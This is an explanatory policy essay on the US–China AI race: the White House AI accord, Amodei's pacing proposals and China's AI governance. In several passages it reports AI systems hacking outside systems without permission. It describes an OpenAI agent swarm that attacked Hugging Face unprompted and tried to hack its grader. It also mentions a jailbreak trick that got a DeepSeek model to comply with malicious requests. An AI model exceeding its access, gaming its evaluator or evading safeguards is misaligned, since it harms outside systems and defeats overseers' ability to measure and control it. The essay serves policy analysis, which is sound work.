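The administration finished its framework in August and kept it secret, so only a small circle can check how the system works. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. It was still unpublished a month later, when Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed some of what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

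Secrecy again raises the James Madison Institute's fear of political concessions. Conner imagines a president who gives the latest model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to its Democratic counterpart, or who holds back one company's model while approving one from a firm his family has invested in. Free-market conservatives and a progressive think tank are worried about the same power, but they disagree about the remedy. Conner wants Congress to write public rules, with a right to appeal to a court, while the institute wants testing to remain truly voluntary.

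RANE, which analyses political risk for businesses, warned that limits on releases and exports threatened to slow American innovation and "hand Chinese rivals a victory". The administration itself uses this argument against regulation. However, the delays were short. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, GPT-5.6 waited 12 days for its full release, and both companies could keep training new models. Supporters can reasonably argue that a brief restriction on a model with dangerous hacking skills is less burdensome than a permanent law, and that a rival who obtained such a model would gain more than the United States would lose from the delay. Even Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But anyone who makes this argument accepts that haste is sometimes worse than delay, so they can't reject a proposed safety test merely because it takes a few weeks.

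### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump returned to self-regulation. He and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that he ordered federal agencies to adopt in place of "artificial intelligence" on the same day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

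- internal checks on what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking
- an internal team that makes sure those checks work and that somebody fixes the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors, to which the auditors and the internal teams report

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. These promises are substantial, and the outside auditor in particular goes beyond what a company would do just to look responsible. But the accord creates no legal requirements, so a company could skip its audit without breaking the law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

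Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), whereas Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang argued that "trust and innovation are not in conflict". That is true when customers prefer a product they can rely on, but less obviously true of six companies racing one another, because the one that cuts its audit short may launch first. The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law.

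That month brought evidence that AI companies were policing themselves poorly. Anthropic had just disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Supporters can point out that the companies disclosed many of these incidents themselves, though opponents can answer that it was a newspaper that revealed the warnings at OpenAI.

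### Voters and the water skier

Most Americans seem to want more than an accord. ChinaTechNews summarises an analysis that cites polling in which about eight in ten respondents supported more AI regulation, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. The administration's supporters have some reason to discount such figures, since people who favour regulation in general may oppose a particular law, or one that they think would help China. The Senate's vote is harder to discount, because senators heard the China argument at length before all but one rejected the ban.

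The same analysis disputes the idea that American restraint would help China. It compares the two countries to a speedboat pulling a water skier, who slows down when the boat does. Chinese developers have only about a tenth as much computing power as American developers, so they rely on distilling American models. The analysis also notes that China introduced major AI rules in 2021 and that its leaders have called for stronger oversight, which weakens the argument that only the United States would be restricting itself.

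Vance had already argued for urgency in July 2025, when he told an audience in Washington that America had the best hardware and software but couldn't rest on its laurels. "If we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders," he added (Fortune, 2025). For supporters who share this view, the comparison to a water skier offers little comfort, because a follower that learns to build the technology itself no longer depends on the leader.

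## The case for a lead large enough to allow caution

Dario Amodei agrees with Trump that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI, but he wants to use the lead differently. He and his company, Anthropic, argue that democracies should widen their lead, mainly by keeping advanced chips out of China, and then give up part of it to develop AI more carefully.

Suppose American models are six months ahead and China carries on at full speed. If American developers spend an extra four months on safety, they keep a two-month lead, but if they spend eight, they fall two months behind. With an 18-month lead, they could spend a year on safety and still be six months ahead. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critique of his views. He therefore accepts most of the falling-behind argument, including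 that a lead brings great power, that caution takes time and that China might not slow down too. But he wants China to be too far behind to overtake while democracies take that time.

Anthropic would profit from much of this. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, and a common speed limit would bind its American ones. The company was worth $965 billion when it filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). However, it has presumably lost customers by refusing, since September 2025, to serve companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese firms, a policy Chhabra (2025) described to the Senate on Anthropic's behalf.

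### Two scenarios for 2028

In January 2025 Amodei wanted the lead for the power it would bring. DeepSeek had just released a model that came close to American ones at a lower cost, which raised the question of whether chip controls were still worth having. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that they mattered more than ever. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. If China could get those chips, he argued, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by devoting more of its talent and money to military uses. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies would have the technology to themselves for a while, and might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI. He didn't ask American companies to slow down.

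Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, estimates that American models are at least several months ahead, and that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted now. According to the paper, Chinese developers have excellent researchers but too few chips, and they keep up by smuggling chips, using data centres abroad and distilling American models. Anthropic wants Washington to close these routes and promote exports of American AI.

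The paper objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. It describes a continuing contest on four fronts:

- **Intelligence:** which countries develop the most capable models.
- **Domestic adoption:** which countries make the best use of AI in business and government.
- **Global distribution:** whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on.
- **Resilience:** which countries stay politically stable while AI changes their economies.

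Anthropic considers intelligence the most important factor, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply. It defers discussion of resilience. Its two scenarios differ as follows.

| | Democracies are far ahead | China is close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | American models lead by 12 to 24 months, and the lead is growing | Chinese models are a few months behind |
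| Domestic adoption | Rapid adoption brings unprecedented growth | China gets more out of slightly weaker models because it adopts them faster |
| Global distribution | Chinese companies compete only in a small group of autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba data centres sell cheap, adequate AI, especially to poorer countries |
| Security | AI helps democracies keep Chinese hackers out | Chinese military hackers get further into critical infrastructure |

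In the first scenario, China would have to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models gained in 2028. Anthropic says this would give democracies time to set rules for the technology.

The scenarios illustrate the argument without testing it. Each combines one policy choice with a full set of consequences, all good or all bad, and the paper doesn't say how likely either is. It leaves out the mixed cases. Washington could tighten the controls and find that China catches up with its own chips, or it could relax them and stay well ahead because American companies have more money. Anthropic does discuss the first possibility, and argues that years of state investment have brought China little success in the hardest parts of chipmaking. (The section on the size of the gap covers the figures on compute.)

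### Why a close race might discourage caution

The paper also gives a safety reason for wanting such a large lead. If Chinese developers are close behind, the pressure to compete could lead companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly. Governments may also hesitate to regulate, for fear of falling behind. A bigger lead would therefore weaken the main political objection to safety rules.

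This is plausible, but most of the paper's evidence is about the safety of Chinese AI. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which used a common trick for getting around safeguards and found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These findings are a reason to care who leads, but they aren't evidence about whether American developers get more careless as China gets closer.

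Politicians also do not necessarily relax when they feel safely ahead. Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, saying he wanted to keep the American lead, and that reason would apply to a lead of any size.

American companies also race one another. A two-year lead over China would give OpenAI no extra time for testing if it expected Anthropic to release a better model next week. One sceptic told Scientific American in June that Elon Musk would never slow down, even leaving China aside.

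### From a lead to a slowdown

The May paper recommended nothing to Washington that would require American developers to be careful. The next month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government regulate frontier models roughly as it regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each model for its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, for the risk that people lose control of it, and for its ability to automate AI research. The government could then block or reverse a release.

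Amodei also called for a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries and gradually attract new members. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a cold war playbook* called this Cold War logic.

Around the same time, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that other developers agreed and someone could enforce it. It saw little point in a single lab pausing alone, which it said "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that was missing. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a short commentary (Downes, 2026), quotes the remark.

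Employees across the industry made a similar argument in July. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that models could then improve faster than people can understand or control them. Every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to coordinate a slowdown. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

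The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch on 28 July and later 1,171, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers wanted governments to be able to restrain their own employers as well as their employers' competitors.

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics called the letter naive about China and asked why the companies didn't just stop. The letter cites the prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. This is a better reason for a company to refuse a long halt than a short delay, because a company with a comfortable lead can delay briefly and still be ahead. The think tank IFP examined the case for pacing and agreed that governments should make some preparations. But it found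 the word "pacing" vague enough to cover many different policies, and warned that slowing down would also delay AI's benefits.

### Amodei's September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down. One of the two developments that convinced him was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. This was mostly because AI was increasingly doing the work of building the next generation, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

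The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems without being asked to, including Hugging Face's. Some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed. The agents also tried to hack the "grader" evaluating their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet by turning ordinary computers into a network it controlled. He added that Anthropic and others had seen similar but milder incidents.

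By "pacing" he means making sure that companies take long enough to make their models safe, and that outsiders confirm it. Training would continue. His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside experts, such as the evaluation group METR, the same kind of access as its employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as how the finished models behave. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
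2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Governments would have to help, partly because competition law restricts what rivals may agree.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

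The second step would deal with the rivalry between American companies, which a lead over China can't do. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. OpenAI had its own reasons to agree, since its agents had caused the incident and a limit on everyone would also hold back Anthropic, which was beating it commercially at the time. Musk, whose company also builds frontier models, responded favourably as well, contrary to the sceptic's prediction.

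Amodei thought a pause made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because he didn't see what anyone would do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to act coherently on their own or to deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

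This argument is good for laboratory research but weaker for politics. Amodei also wants time for society to discuss how it uses AI, and legislators could have used extra time in 2023 to write laws and train inspectors, even if researchers had little to learn from the models of the day.

### The November proposals and delays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into five principles for an American law: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits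 from it, and he believes that people can build it safely, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Anthropic also took steps by itself. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, so that it could improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend). Smaller research projects continued. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

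These measures cost the company something, and they go beyond its view in June that there was little point in one lab pausing alone. But 14 days is much less than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require. Presumably Anthropic is reluctant to wait that long while its competitors don't have to. (The section on slowing down alone covers forecasters' estimates of how much the training delay achieved.)

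### What counts as a lead, and how China might react

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains what a lead is. A country can be ahead in one respect and behind in another. Whether a lead is dangerous depends on what it allows one side to do to the other, whether it holds outside benchmarks, and whether it will outlast the next model release. If China could break into American weapons systems and the United States could neither detect nor stop the attacks, China would have a serious advantage even if its models scored lower overall.

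Anthropic's May paper partly addresses this by separating four fronts and stating its goal in months. But it doesn't explain how to measure a lead in months, or what a country could do with a 12-month lead that it couldn't do with a six-month one. Amodei's June essay suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. That comparison is hard to plan policy around because three years is longer than the lead Anthropic is aiming for.

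The comparison also helps explain Bauschard's other worry, that a dominant United States might provoke the conflict it wants to avoid. If Chinese leaders believe they will soon be the swordsmen, they have a reason to act while the two sides are still evenly matched. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were nearing AGI. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and prompt it to arm too.

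Anthropic expects the opposite. In its first scenario, an overwhelming advantage deters aggression and gives Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI rules. Both predictions could be right, because a large lead may invite an attack while it is growing and deter one once it exists. Amodei has also said the aim is to deny China military dominance, and that everyone should share the benefits of AI in science and medicine. China has little reason to find this reassuring, because the same chips could train a medical model or a military one.

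In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay as a product of Cold War thinking. Later that month, however, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments can evidently agree on small things while the chip controls remain, but Amodei's third step requires China to accept more than a hotline.

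### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but doesn't trust him to set the pace of frontier AI. Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slowdown. It had just reported two profitable quarters in a row and was telling potential investors about a market worth $30 trillion. Karpf observes that Amodei was worried about AI, but not enough to delay going public. Each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and Karpf expects the company to revise them if they ever hinder it.

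Karpf's most specific criticism is of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires banks to admit supervisors and backs them with heavy fines. An evaluator whom Anthropic admits voluntarily has no such power. Pay is also a problem. If evaluators earn as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money will probably come from investors in the industry. If they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

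Karpf's charge that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself doesn't fit the November essay well, because Amodei also wants the law to require evaluators. His September essay called on governments to impose them on other frontier companies, and the November principles include them. He also opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they have followed the rules. A company that just wanted a convenient law would probably ask for the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes both passages and agrees with them. Karpf's question about who pays the evaluators is still a good one, and a legal requirement wouldn't settle it by itself.

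### The "gift to China"

Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Leavy's article had the phrase "a gift to China" in its title. In August, David Sacks had already attacked Amodei's milder plan for mandatory tests as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. He said the plan would handicap the United States because China would not adopt the same constraints (Fortune, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*).

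Amodei replies that he would slow down only as far as the American lead allows, and would hold China back at the same time. In his November essay, he supports three bills in Congress that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking tools. Washington has complained about the slowdown, which could help China, and Beijing about the controls, which would hurt it. Amodei would also let government-approved private organisations carry out the tests, so companies might not have to queue for a single agency.

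The dates are a bigger problem for Amodei. He hopes to gain a year or two for safety research, but by his own rule democracies can't slow down by more than the American lead, which Anthropic estimated in May at several months. A lead of 12 to 24 months would be enough, but in Anthropic's scenario the United States has one in 2028, and Amodei needs the extra time sooner because he fears that a swarm could take over the internet by the autumn of 2027 at the latest. Unless chip controls work much faster than the scenario assumes, that time will have to come from Chinese restraint, or from Chinese developers slowing down because they have fewer new American models to copy.

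### Racing in order to slow down

If caution requires a large lead, every developer has a reason to hurry now and be careful later. Chinese developers could adopt the same reasoning, and then neither side would ever feel far enough ahead to slow down. Anthropic's own first scenario gives some support to this criticism. In 2028 the United States is one or two years ahead and its lead is still growing, so American developers can't have given up much of it for safety. (The section on racing as a danger covers formal models of how a lead affects caution.)

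A country can widen its lead by speeding up, which makes AI arrive sooner, or by slowing its rival down. Chip controls slow the rival, and in principle they let the United States gain time without any American company working faster. In practice, Anthropic does both, because it supports the controls and also builds some of the most capable models in the world.

Amodei's strategy for Anthropic is a "race to the top", in which the company adopts good safety practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He acknowledges that the strategy works better for a market leader, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

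Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore racing towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, where safety standards are still woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company that is behind can still influence the others, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could give up more than six weeks of its commercial lead and still have some influence over its competitors.

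## China's case: catching up under state direction

China's leaders worried about falling behind in AI long before American companies talked about slowing down. They mostly fear that China will depend on technology that a hostile country can withhold. In response, the government supports rapid development but requires companies to submit many AI services to it before the public can use them.

### The fear of being cut off

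In May 2018 Xi Jinping, China's leader, told the country's top scientists that others still controlled key technologies that China needed, such as high-end chips and basic software. He warned that a country can't count on buying these when it needs them, so China had to master them itself. At the time, the first Trump administration was showing that it might interfere with China's access to key components. Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the speech three years later as *Strive to Become the World’s Primary Center for Science* (2021).

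Xi presented the new technological revolution as an opportunity that might pass quickly, and he wanted China to seize it to achieve "rejuvenation". The party uses that word for recovering from the century after 1840, when foreign powers with better weapons and more industry repeatedly defeated the country. His audience saw those defeats as the result of falling behind in technology.

Xi's argument requires only that the United States stop selling chips to China, whereas Johnson's warning about China requires the rival to build superhuman AI or plan an attack. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips. According to Chan, the first Trump administration stopped the Chinese technology company Huawei from using the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. The wider controls of 2022 and 2023 then convinced Chinese policymakers to try to make nearly everything in the chip supply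 chain at home, and the precautions each country has taken have confirmed the other's fears.

Xi repeated the point in April 2025 to the Politburo, the party's leadership body. According to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, he said that to "win superiority" in AI, China would have to master high-end chips and build a system of hardware and software under its own control. Chan cites an estimate that Chinese suppliers had nearly 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had 90% or more before 2023. But he expects individual Chinese chips to remain well behind Nvidia's best.

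The government's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve self-reliance, according to Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*. Many researchers noticed the plan's confidence. Five years earlier, Chinese science policymakers mainly didn't want to be "too far behind the US", the researcher Meicen Sun recalled in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026).

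The fear of dependence is a much better argument for spending on chips than for light regulation, because testing a chatbot for safety doesn't make China any more dependent on Nvidia.

### Goals and adoption targets

China's central government, the State Council, made AI a national priority in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). It called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted a "first-mover advantage", but admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. It later added adoption targets in *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the policy behind AI Plus.

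| Deadline | Goals in the 2017 plan | Goals in AI Plus |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries; core AI industry above 150 billion yuan | |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies; core industry above 400 billion yuan | |
| 2027 | | More than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre; core industry above 1 trillion yuan | More than 90% adoption |
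| 2035 | | Complete the move to an "intelligent" economy and society |

The adoption targets are less precise than they look. The council's list of smart devices includes phones, computers, household appliances and connected cars, and the target doesn't specify what the 70% is a share of. China could therefore come close to the target through people replacing their phones, even if its factories changed very little. A related manufacturing policy, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by Georgetown University's CSET), has more concrete goals, including a plan to select 1,000 companies as models for the others.

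The State Council also supports the technology that adoption depends on. It wants better AI chips, very large computing clusters and a national network that moves computing work to western China, where land and power are cheap. It encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects, and it asks officials to tolerate some failed experiments. (The section on investment covers the state's funds.)

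State direction can waste money when every province pursues the same fashionable industry. In 2026, Xi told local governments not to blindly follow trends or copy one another, according to Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*. Rebecca Arcesati warns in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for the Berlin think tank MERICS, that embracing AI so completely does not guarantee success.

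### How China combines speed with control

While the central government promoted AI, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, wrote binding rules for the uses that worried it most. Three sets of rules came into force within 18 months:

- **Recommendation algorithms (March 2022).** Platforms must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and those that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the regulator.
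- **Synthetic media (January 2023).** Providers must label realistic generated or altered content, such as deepfakes, and check their users' identities.
- **Generative AI (August 2023).** Providers are responsible for what their public services generate, and must respect "core socialist values" as well as privacy and intellectual property.

A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must first assess the chatbot's security and file the results with the regulator. Officials can then ask for changes before the launch. This process is close to the licensing that Trump's supporters say would make the United States lose the race, yet Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leading American models.

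However, the generative AI rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt research and companies' internal tools, so a developer can train a powerful model without asking the regulator. The review therefore delays the product more than the research. Much of the review also concerns political content, and a model could avoid every forbidden subject and still help someone write malicious software. China's example shows that a country can require approval before release and remain competitive, but not how a strict safety test for frontier models would affect competitiveness.

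The state also wants to use AI for control. In the 2017 plan, the State Council expected AI to detect changes in the psychology of groups and help maintain social stability. Officials who want to use AI this way have good reason to promote it and to watch who else uses it.

AI Plus asks officials to "optimize" the security assessment and filing system. That could mean stricter checks or faster approvals, though companies would probably welcome only faster approvals.

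### Warnings about loss of control

Chinese leaders increasingly discuss the danger of losing control of AI, which these content rules hardly address. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for keeping AI under human control at all times. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar statements. MIRI, an American research institute, campaigns for international limits on superintelligence, and it chose statements that make an agreement look possible.

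On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The promise of legislation repeats earlier ones. The 2017 plan aimed for initial AI laws and safety assessments by 2025, Xi asked the Politburo for faster legislation in April 2025, and the government promised more in its AI Plus policy that August. Life-cycle standards could be a bigger change if they cover how companies train and test a model as well as how they release it.

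Qiushi went further that month. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The article warned that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, considered the passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

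Qing also describes more immediate harms. In 2026 criminals used AI to attack water and electricity systems in several cities, and others used open-source tools to mass-produce fake content. The misuse of open-source tools is awkward for a government that promotes open-source AI. Qing calls for better cooperation on finding and reporting flaws, but doesn't propose restricting open-source AI.

The proposed remedies are milder than the warning. *Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), another extract from the essay on Qiushi's website, proposes that governments set safety red lines but leave industry reasonable room to experiment. It also proposes that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. That may be realistic, but cooperation on flood forecasts would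 do little about a model that escapes its developer's control. Qing doesn't call for a pause in frontier training.

In another commentary on the site, *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, Zhong Yan (2026) argues that caution need not mean stopping. Zhong compares the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems to a student who climbs out of an exam to search the teacher's office for the answers, and concludes that countries should improve their rules while they develop AI. In Zhong's view, the EU regulates so strictly that it hampers innovation, while the United States leaves too much to the market and neglects safety. This comparison favors China by presenting its approach as the sensible middle.

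### China's proposals for the rest of the world

China also wants a large part in writing international rules. In July 2025 it presented the 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), which would make the United Nations the main forum. The ministry proposed stricter management for riskier AI, testing systems, shared information about threats and ways for countries to recognise one another's safety assessments.

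The same plan calls on countries to remove "technology barriers" and help poorer ones obtain computing power. These proposals would suit many developing countries as well as China, which wants an end to American export controls and more foreign customers for its models. A UN process would give China many potential allies against Washington. In 2026 China also set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Qing presents as a response to requests from developing countries.

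China's proposals may be sincere even though China has an interest in them, just as Amodei may be sincere despite Anthropic's commercial interest. But a government can support common rules in general and still reject any rule that would keep its own companies behind.

### How China interprets the American slowdown debate

Chinese state media argue that Americans who want to slow down AI development and Americans who refuse to are both trying to contain China, a view that Qi attributes to Chinese experts in the state-run Global Times. In their view, Johnson openly defends American dominance, while Amodei proposes a slowdown with tighter chip controls. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that a leader who is finding it harder to stay ahead would like the others to slow down.

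The experts have a point about Amodei, because he does want to widen the American lead before using it up on safety. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, objected more generally in the same newspaper. He told Chen that AI governance shouldn't become a way to lock in existing technological advantages, and that the American preoccupation with China risked pushing safety aside. Developers that agreed to stop at today's level would indeed be preserving the current ranking, which is easier for the leader to accept.

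This interpretation doesn't explain the employees who asked for tools to slow their own companies as well, and it conflicts with what Qiushi has published. Li Yong, a trade researcher, told the Global Times that American companies' talk of runaway AI was a story meant to protect their interests. But Zhong had treated OpenAI's incident as a genuine loss of control, and two months after Li spoke, Qing warned about human survival. Evidently, Chinese commentators take the danger more seriously when they aren't discussing an American proposal.

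Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also attacked the American debate, saying that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, gives a simpler reason for Beijing's reluctance. AI that rapidly improves itself doesn't yet seem imminent in China, so Chinese authorities can regard it as an American problem and invite American companies to slow down alone.

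### Whether China is racing for the frontier

The American case for hurrying is much weaker if China isn't trying to build superhuman AI first. Chan's *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings, makes the best-known argument that it isn't, and he developed that argument in his testimony to Congress. He thinks Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about four other things.

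- **Efficiency.** Chinese developers look for ways to do more with fewer chips. A "mixture-of-experts" model, for instance, uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. Developers also store parameters less precisely to save memory.
- **Openness.** Free models attract developers who can't or won't pay American prices. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.
- **Robotics.** China already makes the batteries, sensors and motors that robots need. One manufacturer, Unitree, reported making more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.
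- **Adoption.** The government wants AI in factories, hospitals and schools, where even a slightly weaker model can be useful.

Chan concedes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI. Other evidence suggests the government also cares about being at the frontier. Xi told the Politburo what China must do to win superiority in AI, and the 2017 plan sets a goal of world-leading theory and technology by 2030. According to Trivium China, the latest five-year plan is the first major national policy document to mention AGI explicitly. In it, the government promises only to "explore" ways of developing AGI, which Trivium reads as doubt that ever-larger models are the only route.

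Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is good evidence for both views. Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth out of 189. Its size suggests that Moonshot wants it to do more than answer questions in a factory. But the model uses only about 104 billion of its parameters at a time, less than 4%, and Moonshot published it for anyone to download. A company can therefore pursue efficiency and openness while trying to match the best American models.

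Chan attributes Chinese developers' focus on efficiency largely to necessity, since they have too few chips and less money than their American competitors. If so, they might race for the frontier in earnest once they had more of both. American Affairs, a US policy journal, argues instead that Beijing wants to lead in AI but measures success by how widely people use it. On that view, more chips wouldn't necessarily change what the government wants. Chan has since put more emphasis on the rivalry, describing "a contest between nations over global power and influence" in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*.

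The evidence suggests that several Chinese companies are trying to reach the frontier, and that the government helps them but hasn't made AGI its overriding goal. That could change, so an American official who believes that AGI would bring lasting dominance can't rely on Beijing's present priorities, especially if American progress might change them. But AI Plus doesn't prove that China is already rushing to superintelligence.

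### Safety at Chinese labs

Chinese companies publish little about the safety of their models. Anthropic's May 2026 paper noted that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had released test results as of 2025. It also noted that American government testers got a DeepSeek model to comply with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chan, who is less hostile to China than Anthropic is, agrees that Chinese models are worse at resisting such requests.

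These figures have limits. One compares published results, and the other comes from testing a DeepSeek model rather than the whole industry. Anthropic and the US government also have reasons to emphasise Chinese weaknesses. Still, a gap of 86 percentage points is too large to dismiss as a matter of presentation. The gap is particularly serious for open-weight models, because users can run them without the filters a company adds to its own website.

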